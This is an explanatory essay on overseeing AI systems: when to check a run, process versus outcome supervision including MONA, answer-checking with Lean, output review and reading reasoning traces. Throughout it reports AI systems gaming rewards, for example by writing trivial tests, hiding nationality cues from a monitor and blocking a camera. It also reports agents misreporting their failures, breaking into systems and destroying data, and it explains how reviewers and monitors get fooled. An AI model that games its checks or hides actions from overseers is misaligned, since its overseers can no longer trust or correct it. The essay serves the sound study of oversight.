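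Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, tested how much this matters in planning truck deliveries and scheduling jobs on a machine. Checks carried no penalty. They compared three ways of deciding when to stop: a fixed stopping time, a policy based on the current solution's quality, and a "performance profile tree" that takes account of the run's whole history. They scored each method relative to the best stopping time in hindsight, which would score 1.

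| Stopping method | Lowest score, truck deliveries | Lowest score, machine scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, chosen before the run | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Policy based on current quality | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Policy based on the whole history | 0.93 | 0.99 |

All three policies did well when the penalty for computing was almost zero or extremely high. At intermediate penalties, the policy based on current quality often let runs continue after they had stopped improving. Checking at every step with a poor model of progress was therefore much worse than not checking at all. An overseer should record how a run reached its present state as well as how good its answer looks now.

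### Predicting progress, and the limits of metareasoning

Svegliato and colleagues' program needs no records of earlier runs. About every tenth of a second, it measures the current answer, fits a curve to this run's measurements so far, and extends the curve into the future. It stops the run when no later point on the curve is worth more than the current answer. On the travelling salesman problem, the prediction error was below 21% at the start and below 7% by the end.

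This method did better than Hansen and Zilberstein's policy, even though that policy is optimal if its model of progress is right. Svegliato and colleagues explain that real runs often differ from the records used to build the model. Their own method relies instead on the early part of a run indicating the shape of the rest. In the example with the sudden jump from 40 to 80, a smooth curve fitted to the flat first step would predict no improvement, and the program would stop too early.

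*Learning When to Quit* (2021) presents a method for robots that plan their movements. Once the planner has found a first workable path, the method decides whether to keep improving it. It learns how to decide from related planning problems and can also use the history of path quality in the current run.

Metareasoning also takes time that could otherwise be spent carrying out the solution, and Horvitz and Breese (1990) study how to divide the total between the two in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. This overhead is manageable for a single run with a known profile. If checks use no resources, the work of calculating the policy grows only with the number of time steps and the square of the number of quality levels.

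Metareasoning becomes harder when there is more than one thing to think about. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing a fixed amount of time among several problems is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This holds even if the system can predict its progress on each problem perfectly, but the task becomes easy if every problem has diminishing returns throughout. They also prove that choosing which of several options to evaluate first is NP-hard, or at least as difficult, even if each evaluation takes a single step and has only two possible results. Choosing a limited number of tests to determine the state of the world is harder still in general. Carlin and Zilberstein add that coordinating several systems is NP-complete when each has information only about its own progress and any one of them can stop the others.

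An overseer of a single run may therefore be able to calculate a good policy, but someone who divides their attention among many agents will usually have to rely on rules of thumb.

### Extending the theory to an outside overseer

In most of this work, the reasoning and the decision to stop serve the same goal, and the only way to intervene is to stop. Extending the theory to an outside overseer of an AI system requires changing three of its assumptions.

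The overseer's goals may differ from the system's. Suppose an agent's next step gains 10 but has a 2% chance of destroying data worth 1,000. If the agent's reward doesn't account for the data, the step is worth 10 to the agent but 10 − 20 = −10 to the data's owner. The function $U$ in the monitoring policy must therefore be the overseer's own, and a system that follows its own value of computation may stop too early or too late for the overseer.

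The overseer may also misjudge the system's progress. In the noisy-check example, errors were random, so the majority verdict of three independent checks would be right about 90% of the time. But the same overseer may fall for a plausible but mistaken argument every time, and then further checks take more effort without adding much information. An overseer who reads a reasoning trace also depends on evidence that the system itself has written.

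If an intervention changes the system's course, probabilities measured on undisturbed runs no longer apply. When a system has ways to recover a failing task besides abandoning it, Hansen and Cohen suggest handling this by treating each recovery option as a separate task with its own probabilities and costs, and choosing the option with the highest expected value. An overseer could compare continuing, stopping, redirecting and restarting in the same way.

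With these changes, the net value of a check is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - C,$$

where $o$ is what the overseer observes, $a$ is one of the available responses and $U$ is the overseer's utility. The first term is the average value of responding in the best way to each possible observation. The second is the value of the best choice without looking. If the overseer interprets the observations correctly, the first term is never smaller than the second, and a check can be a mistake only because of its cost. An overseer who puts too much trust in a poor check may do worse than one who never looks.

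An overseer also needs experience to estimate these values, and stopping a run removes some of the evidence. Hansen and Cohen found this problem in a program that learned by trial and error when to abandon a task. If its rule was too cautious, the program could correct it only by occasionally continuing a task it would normally have abandoned. Similarly, a person who stops every run that looks odd never finds out how many would have recovered. Letting some of them continue would provide that evidence, but this is acceptable only where a failure would do little harm.

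### A worked comparison of midway and final checks

In this example with invented figures, an agent prepares invoices for a company's customers. Halfway through, it has to choose an exchange rate, and there is a 0.2 chance it chooses the wrong one. If the mistake goes unnoticed, it costs the company 100.

An overseer can check the work halfway, review the finished invoices, or do both. Each check costs 2. The midway check catches 60% of errors but raises a false alarm on 10% of sound runs. The final review catches 70% of errors and never raises a false alarm. Redoing the work always succeeds, and it costs 5 at the midway stage or 10 after the final review.

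With the final review alone, the expected loss is

$$2 + 0.2 \times (0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 100) = 9.4.$$

With the midway check alone, it is

$$2 + 0.2 \times (0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 100) + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 11.0.$$

The final review is better here because it catches enough additional errors to justify the extra work of redoing things. How well using both checks works depends on whether they miss the same errors.

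| Oversight | Checks | False alarms | Redoing faulty work | Missed errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Final review alone | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 6 | 9.4 |
| Midway check alone | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 8 | 11.0 |
| Both, with independent misses | 4 | 0.4 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 7.96 |
| Both, with overlapping misses | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6 | 11.2 |

If the misses are independent, the final review catches 70% of the errors that got past the midway check, and using both is the best choice. If they overlap, the final review catches everything the midway check catches but only a quarter of what it misses. It still catches 70% of errors overall, but the midway check no longer prevents any harm and only finds some errors while they are cheaper to fix. That saves 0.6, while the check and its false alarms cost 2.4. With these figures, adding the midway check to the final review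 is worthwhile only if the review catches more than half of the errors that the midway check misses.

Whether the checks are worthwhile also depends on how likely an error is. If the two checks miss errors independently and everything else stays the same, neither is worthwhile when the chance of an error is below about 3%. Between 3% and 13%, the overseer should use only the final review, and above 13%, the overseer should use both checks.

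The assumption that every redo succeeds favours intervention. Suppose that some midway corrections, including those prompted by false alarms, introduce a new error, and that the final review catches 70% of these errors too. Even if the two checks miss errors independently, adding the midway check no longer helps once about one correction in five introduces an error.

These figures assume that the invoices go out only after the final review. If the agent sends them after the midway check but before the review, the review can no longer prevent the loss. The expected loss with the review alone is then 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22, which is worse than the 20 with no oversight. With the midway check alone, it is still 11.0.

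## The case for supervising the steps of reasoning

Some tasks allow no useful final review because their results take decades to appear or nobody can measure them. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, based their 2022 argument for process supervision on such tasks.

### Tasks with no outcome to learn from

Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people often trust work before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment.

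Ought wanted AI to help with long-range forecasts, policy and research, where data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to get. If developers used outcomes to train a system to predict a vaccine's effects over thirty years, they would have to wait thirty years to reward it. Under process supervision, they divide the task into short parts that a person can judge now. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular reader, a system might search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can judge each part without learning whether the supplements worked.

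Their other argument is that supervising steps guards against reward hacking. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a measurable substitute. A capable enough system will raise that measure in whatever way is easiest, including by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If training uses no outcome measure, the system has none to game. But it can still learn to please the person who marks the steps, so the argument depends on that person being harder to fool about a step than about a result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* similarly claimed that training on step-labelled mathematics teaches a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse.

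Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its final score can almost always improve that score, and that structured systems for vision and language lost out to ones trained this way. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's argument doubted that developers under pressure to raise scores would keep the steps separate. Another replied that a system trained only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which would worry its developers too. Ivan Vendrov questioned whether complex step-based systems are easier to understand. He thought he could predict the failures of a system trained for a known outcome better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code.

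### Approval in foresight

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version that does not require anyone to understand the system's parts. The AI thinks about what to do next, does it, and repeats. Most steps have no effect on training, but occasionally the overseer picks one at random and has the AI generate a few alternatives. The overseer rates these by how good they seem, "without knowing how they will turn out", as Karnofsky put it in comments on the Alignment Forum. Training then makes the preferred kind of step more likely.

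Suppose an AI is meant to make money honestly but commits a small fraud that nobody notices. Under outcome supervision, the extra money counts as success, so training reinforces the fraud. Under Karnofsky's scheme, the money has no effect on training, and the fraud earns a reward only if an overseer reviews and approves the proposal.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, found a gap in this scheme during an exchange with Karnofsky. Suppose the AI breaks into a website while preparing its proposal, reads a textbook that it should have paid for, and writes a better proposal as a result. The overseer approves it and unknowingly rewards the break-in. Karnofsky first suggested denying the AI a web browser while it generated the alternatives for an audit. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a setup in which the AI has no contact with the outside world during any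 thinking that training will reinforce, although it may use a stored copy of the internet.

Karnofsky's scheme supervises the AI's proposed actions and leaves its reasoning trace alone. The AI could brainstorm for five hours in a form no human can follow, and the overseer would judge only the email it then proposed to send. Byrnes at first thought the name "process-based" was misleading because each proposal is itself the outcome of a hidden process.

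### What Byrnes doubts

Byrnes agrees that the scheme solves one problem, in which an AI does something slightly harmful, nobody notices, and training reinforces the behaviour until it becomes serious. He also accepts Karnofsky's view that teaching an AI to make its proposals look better than they are is a much milder fault than teaching it to escape control.

He doubts that the scheme prevents an AI from acquiring dangerous goals of its own. An overseer's opinion of a plan depends partly on the plan's likely results, so the AI has to predict those results to predict what the overseer will approve. Training may then give the AI preferences about long-term results, even though training never rewards those results. These preferences would usually help the AI win approval, but in an unfamiliar situation they might lead it to do something irreversible before anyone could correct it.

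Karnofsky replied that this could happen but was noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Neither had experiments to settle the matter. Byrnes also assumed that reinforcement learning would be central to powerful systems, whereas Karnofsky was more hopeful about systems that mostly imitate human text, though he thought his argument held for both kinds of system.

Byrnes's stronger objection is that the AI might become useless. He imagines an AI that is designing an aircraft and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from many similar questions that lead nowhere. Since the AI gains nothing from the project's success, only the overseer's judgement can push it towards the useful question. An audit good enough to do that might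 take almost as much work as the project.

When an AI requests information, the overseer also can't tell whether it is actually unsure, only whether a person would be. For example, an AI might ask to buy a $225 laser safety standard, saying it is unsure about a rule. It may already know the rule and have learned that overseers approve such requests.

Byrnes thought the loss of capability might be so large that an advanced system of this kind could do nothing significant. He limited the claim to AI that learns roughly as a human brain does, and said the loss might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time. In updates from January and September 2025, he wrote that the proposal was the same idea as MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, which one of MONA's authors had confirmed to him. He did not revise his criticism in those updates.

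### How MONA works

In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI needs at least two steps to earn an undeserved reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise the reward it earns at once plus the rewards that are expected to follow:

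$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The sum gives the system a reason to prepare now for a reward later. MONA removes the sum and trains each action to maximise

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval term, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

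In one of the paper's tasks, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass those tests. A grader checks whether the tests are correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. To use invented pass rates, the model's program might pass 60% of a broad set of tests and all of an easy set.

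| | Broad tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total that trains the test-writing step, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Total that trains the test-writing step, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards easy tests, while MONA gives it no incentive to choose them over broad ones. An overseer who wanted broad tests would have to add a bonus of more than 0.4 under ordinary reinforcement learning, but any bonus would be enough under MONA.

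### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared two training methods that gave the same feedback on each step and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. Reward hacking still appeared under ordinary reinforcement learning, where later rewards do influence earlier steps. Feedback on steps is therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking if the system is also rewarded for what those steps lead to.

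In the programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash learned through ordinary reinforcement learning to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than MONA on the model's own tests, but lower on a separate set that the model never saw in training.

Another task had the same model summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made near-perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When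 the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made little difference.

The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

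The last task was a small grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. The episode should end after one box, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two and score twice. In a version with a neural network, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this trick in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never used it and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

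These results show that removing the incentive works when the hack is known and the environment is simple, but not how common such hacks are elsewhere. The researchers chose settings where hacking would be easy to see, and two of the three tasks had only two steps. They also left out an auction task because the agents never settled into the collusion expected under ordinary reinforcement learning.

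### The dependence on good approval

Approval has to reflect how good a step looks in advance. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing it on results instead. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the summary according to the decision that followed. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that leaked the applicant's nationality led to better decisions.

A skilled forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market to estimate the value of each summary, traders might notice the leak, expect a high score and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the leak without knowing about it.

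MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. In some programming runs, the model wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, a hack that needs only one step. The researchers argue that such hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful. A commenter on a post about the paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah asked whether training would just produce actions that fooled the judges and achieved nothing. One of the three replied that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu page, but would then see the history and approve going back to the booking page. That answer is reasonable for booking a table, but a long engineering project has far more history for the overseer to absorb, which was Byrnes's concern.

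Poor approval can also leave a system harmless but incompetent. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with classifiers trained to estimate it. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about MONA's safety, since an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. More training might improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

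Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could usually detect and repair.

### Correcting a system while it works

Overseeing steps also has advantages after training, when people are using the system. Some harms, such as the loss of Grigorev's database, happen before the task is finished. Farquhar and colleagues note that repairing faults after they appear depends on someone noticing them and being able to fix them before they do serious damage. They describe an agent, trained to earn money, that starts emailing ransomware. A check on outgoing messages could stop the emails before anyone is harmed, whereas a review of the month's profits would come after the victims had paid.

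Correcting an error early also avoids wasting work on the steps that depend on it. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step has a 5% chance of an error that spoils every later step, and every check is perfect.

| Oversight | Expected steps of work |
|---|---|
| Reject a faulty result and start again | 55.8 |
| Find the first error in the result and restart from there | 31.1 |
| Check each step and redo it at once if it is wrong | 21.1 |

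Checking each step requires the least work, but about 21 checks instead of two or three. If every check takes the same effort, checking each step is better than starting over as long as a check takes less effort than 1.9 steps of work. If the final reviewer can locate the first error, that limit falls to about half a step. Much of the advantage of checking each step therefore comes from knowing where the error is, which a final reviewer can sometimes find too.

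### Whether human approval limits the system to human methods

An overseer who approves only understandable steps may limit the system to methods people could have used themselves. The standard example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, and Byrnes makes the same criticism of Karnofsky's scheme.

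People can recognise a good step that they would not have thought of, especially if the system explains it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. If the approval term equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from that point on, a system trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because at each step it can take the expert's action or a better one. But the proof assumes that approval is exact and measures success by the specified reward, so it does not cover cases where the overseer misjudges a step or the reward omits something important.

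The overseer can also get help. Approval during training doesn't have to be as fast as the work, so a developer could commission a research team to assess a single step. This would let the system learn a wider range of methods, but it would be too expensive for most steps. Alternatively, the overseer can approve larger steps and let the system plan within them. In the camera task, letting the agent plan further ahead tended to improve its performance but eventually brought back the trick with the camera. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately.

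The restriction matters more when the final score is more trustworthy. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. With an imperfect measure, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or a reward hack, and an overseer who can't tell which has good reason to reject it. The objection is therefore weakest for thirty-year forecasts and policy advice, the tasks Ought had in mind. It is strongest for work such as formal proofs, where a program can check the result and rejecting a step no human understands may mean losing a correct answer.

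## The case for judging finished results

People who ask an AI for a proof, a program or a delivery route usually want the result rather than the reasoning behind it. If an overseer can tell whether the result is good, an odd step along the way does no harm, and stopping the system because of that step may prevent a correct result. Judging results therefore works best where people can recognise a good result easily and reliably.

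### Checking is often easier than producing

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes one line of arithmetic. Someone given only 8,051 could find its factors by trying the prime numbers in order, which would take 23 divisions to reach 83. The difference in work grows quickly as the numbers get larger.

A system can also deliver something extra that makes its result easier to check. In the divisor problem, simple division cannot rule out a common divisor larger than 21, but suppose the model adds the equation

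$$21 = 7 \times 462 - 3 \times 1071.$$

Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides the right-hand side, and therefore divides 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The overseer now has a complete check that doesn't use the reasoning trace and would work just as well if the model had guessed the answer.

Other results are harder to check, though an overseer can sometimes make the check easy by asking for less. For example, the overseer may have no quick way to confirm that a delivery route is the shortest, but can easily confirm that it reaches every customer and is under 200 kilometres long.

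When answers are quick to check, a system can also make many attempts and the overseer can keep one that passes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested their reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A single attempt was right 79.8% of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, the most common answer was right on 86.7% of the problems and at least one attempt was right on 90.0%, so an overseer who could recognise a right answer would do better than a vote. Reading the reasoning would take much longer than reading 64 short answers. On a wider set of contest problems, the model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and at that length 64 attempts come to more than half a million tokens.

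### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers and not steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by rewarding it almost entirely for correct final answers. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution and ran each piece of code against test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

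$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives each right attempt a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whatever their steps were like. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

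Guo and colleagues had also tried a process reward model, a separate model that scores intermediate steps, and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether a step was correct, because labels from other models may be poor and people cannot label enough steps by hand. They also thought that a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. They did find such scorers good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and they warned that their failure did not prove the method unworkable.

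The reward hacking objection applies to any learned scorer. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek also refused to use learned scorers for final answers, so its decision was as much about using fixed rules instead of learned scorers as about judging results instead of steps.

The DeepSeek team also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's traces were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which might have led an overseer to stop the reasoning. In training the later model, R1, the team added a reward for keeping to one language, and performance fell slightly. This is weak evidence that steering reduces capability, because the effect was small and the reward concerned only one feature of the trace. DeepSeek also steered R1's reasoning through a safety reward that covered the trace as well as the answer.

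DeepSeek's judgement is still the standard account for mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also explains that step-level scoring is absent because a program can check the answers, and adds that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. DeepSeek had also abandoned a search method that explores many branching solutions, partly because text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and partly because it was hard to train a model to value each step. But *DeepSearch* (2025) brings that kind of search back into training with checkable answers, and assigns a value to every intermediate step. Experiments are needed to show whether such values teach a model more than the final answer does.

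### Mathematics that a program can check

A finished mathematical proof can be checked on its own. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write both the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the finished proof follows from the rules of logic, without needing access to the search that produced it or any failed ideas along the way.

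On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. More than 90% of them therefore yielded no result in the release, but that matters little if the overseer only has to judge what the model delivers.

Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog about Lean. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other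 two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This would be expected if Lean catches such errors, but a single mistake was more likely than not to fall among the papers without code anyway. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

Checking a formal proof can be very quick. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that a new checker, con-leche, checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Size can still be an obstacle. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena Project's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic had to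 lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3, \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

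In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so if someone states Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers without excluding 0, the statement is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is fairly safe, because any attempt to prove the statement will fail. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. If someone requires $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such $n$ exists, so the statement is trivially true and Lean will accept a proof that doesn't establish Fermat's theorem.

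Reading the statement can itself be a large task. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but the statement could still be easier to prove than the intended theorem.

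A correct proof may also prove less than its paper claims. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results. On a much smaller scale, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website that rechecked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six different kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formal mathematics, warns that people still need to verify whether its formal statements are faithful to the originals.

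A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies, because an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until the kernel accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) say in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is faithful to the theorem, the theorem is still proved. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written proof has to check it separately.

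The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited an error in the kernel. An outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the proof because of an unrelated error. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error of this kind that a kernel had missed.

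Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One, con-leche, has a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, although the software that runs it could still have faults. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Others expect problems, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours.

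### Code, advice and other results without a certificate

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean's kernel. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs cannot reliably catch its errors, because AI systems make mistakes at rates and in patterns that reviewers miss. Testing in advance cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and some of those actions are irreversible. The paper concludes that people must assess an agent while it is running.

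Large code changes illustrate the problem. According to the paper, experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are short programs that each check one part of the code. Suppose a change fails on one input in a thousand. If developers test it on 500 typical inputs, the chance that every test passes is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. They would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

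A defender of output review can reply that release doesn't have to happen all at once. With a million uses a day, the developers could first give the new version to 1% of users:

| Check | Inputs | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test suite | 500 | 39% | 0 |
| Larger test suite | 3,000 | 95% | 0 |
| One day's release to 1% of users | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
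| One day's release to everyone | 1,000,000 | Almost certain | 1,000 |

Staged release would limit the damage to about ten failures if somebody notices them and the developers can restore the old version. It works less well for a fault that appears only at the end of the year, or for a security flaw, since attackers will look for the one input that triggers it.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument also does not show that watching an agent live works better. They say that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review, and several of their remedies are forms of output review on a smaller scale. For example, an agent can complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together once a program has checked whatever needs no human judgement.

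For irreversible actions, they recommend that the agent get explicit verification first, which makes the proposed action the output under review. This helps only if the reviewer can foresee the consequences. Grigorev did not foresee them when he saw his agent's proposal to destroy the duplicate resources and thought it logical. Trying a command on a copy of the system gives the reviewer an actual result to judge while the original is still safe. But no copy can realistically stand in for a customer who receives a misleading email. OpenAI could withdraw three faulty papers within a day because publishing them had no irreversible effects.

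Long-range advice is even harder to judge, because neither tests nor a trial release will show in time whether a thirty-year plan was good. An adviser can add predictions for the coming year, which the overseer can check, but someone who is right about next year may be wrong about the next thirty. Apart from checking such predictions, the overseer has to judge how convincing the advice is. DeepSeek had a similar problem with general questions that have no single right answer. It used a learned scorer for these, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

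### Outputs made to look good

Judging results can also teach a system to please the judge. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent explanations without examining them, and developers treat the approvals as a sign of success. Training on those approvals would then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intended it. A system that can predict which parts its reviewer will not inspect could also leave its faults in those parts. The paper cites research in which agents hid their failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for the ones they could not reach.

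One remedy is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, along with 7 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewer has found about 70% of the real errors, so the work had about 10 and about 3 remain. But errors that a system has learned to put where reviewers don't look are harder to spot than planted ones, so this method will underestimate how many remain.

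An overseer can also compare an agent's account of its work with a log of what it did. A report that all the tests passed may look the same whether or not the agent ran them, but the overseer can tell from the log if the agent never ran them.

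## The case for reading the reasoning without steering it

A log of an agent's actions can expose a false report, but it may not show what the agent is trying to do until the damage is done. The agent's reasoning trace sometimes shows this earlier. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's later analysis, cited in *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor reading the agents' traces would have detected the first activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

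Supporters of the third position want overseers to use traces in this way but want developers to keep them out of the reward, so that training does not reward a model for making its trace look better without changing its behavior.

### Why a trace can be better evidence than an answer

Developers train a model's answers to look harmless, but its reasoning trace is under much less pressure to look harmless if they reward only results. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their rewards have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces. They cite experiments published in March 2025 by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI as evidence that a monitor can catch more misbehaviour by reading traces than by watching actions alone.

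Korbak and colleagues attribute this openness partly to necessity. If the most dangerous plans need long chains of reasoning, and those chains have to pass through the trace, a model can't carry out the plans without leaving some evidence. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning, but only because it tends to. An innocent-looking trace on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the model may not have needed to write anything incriminating.

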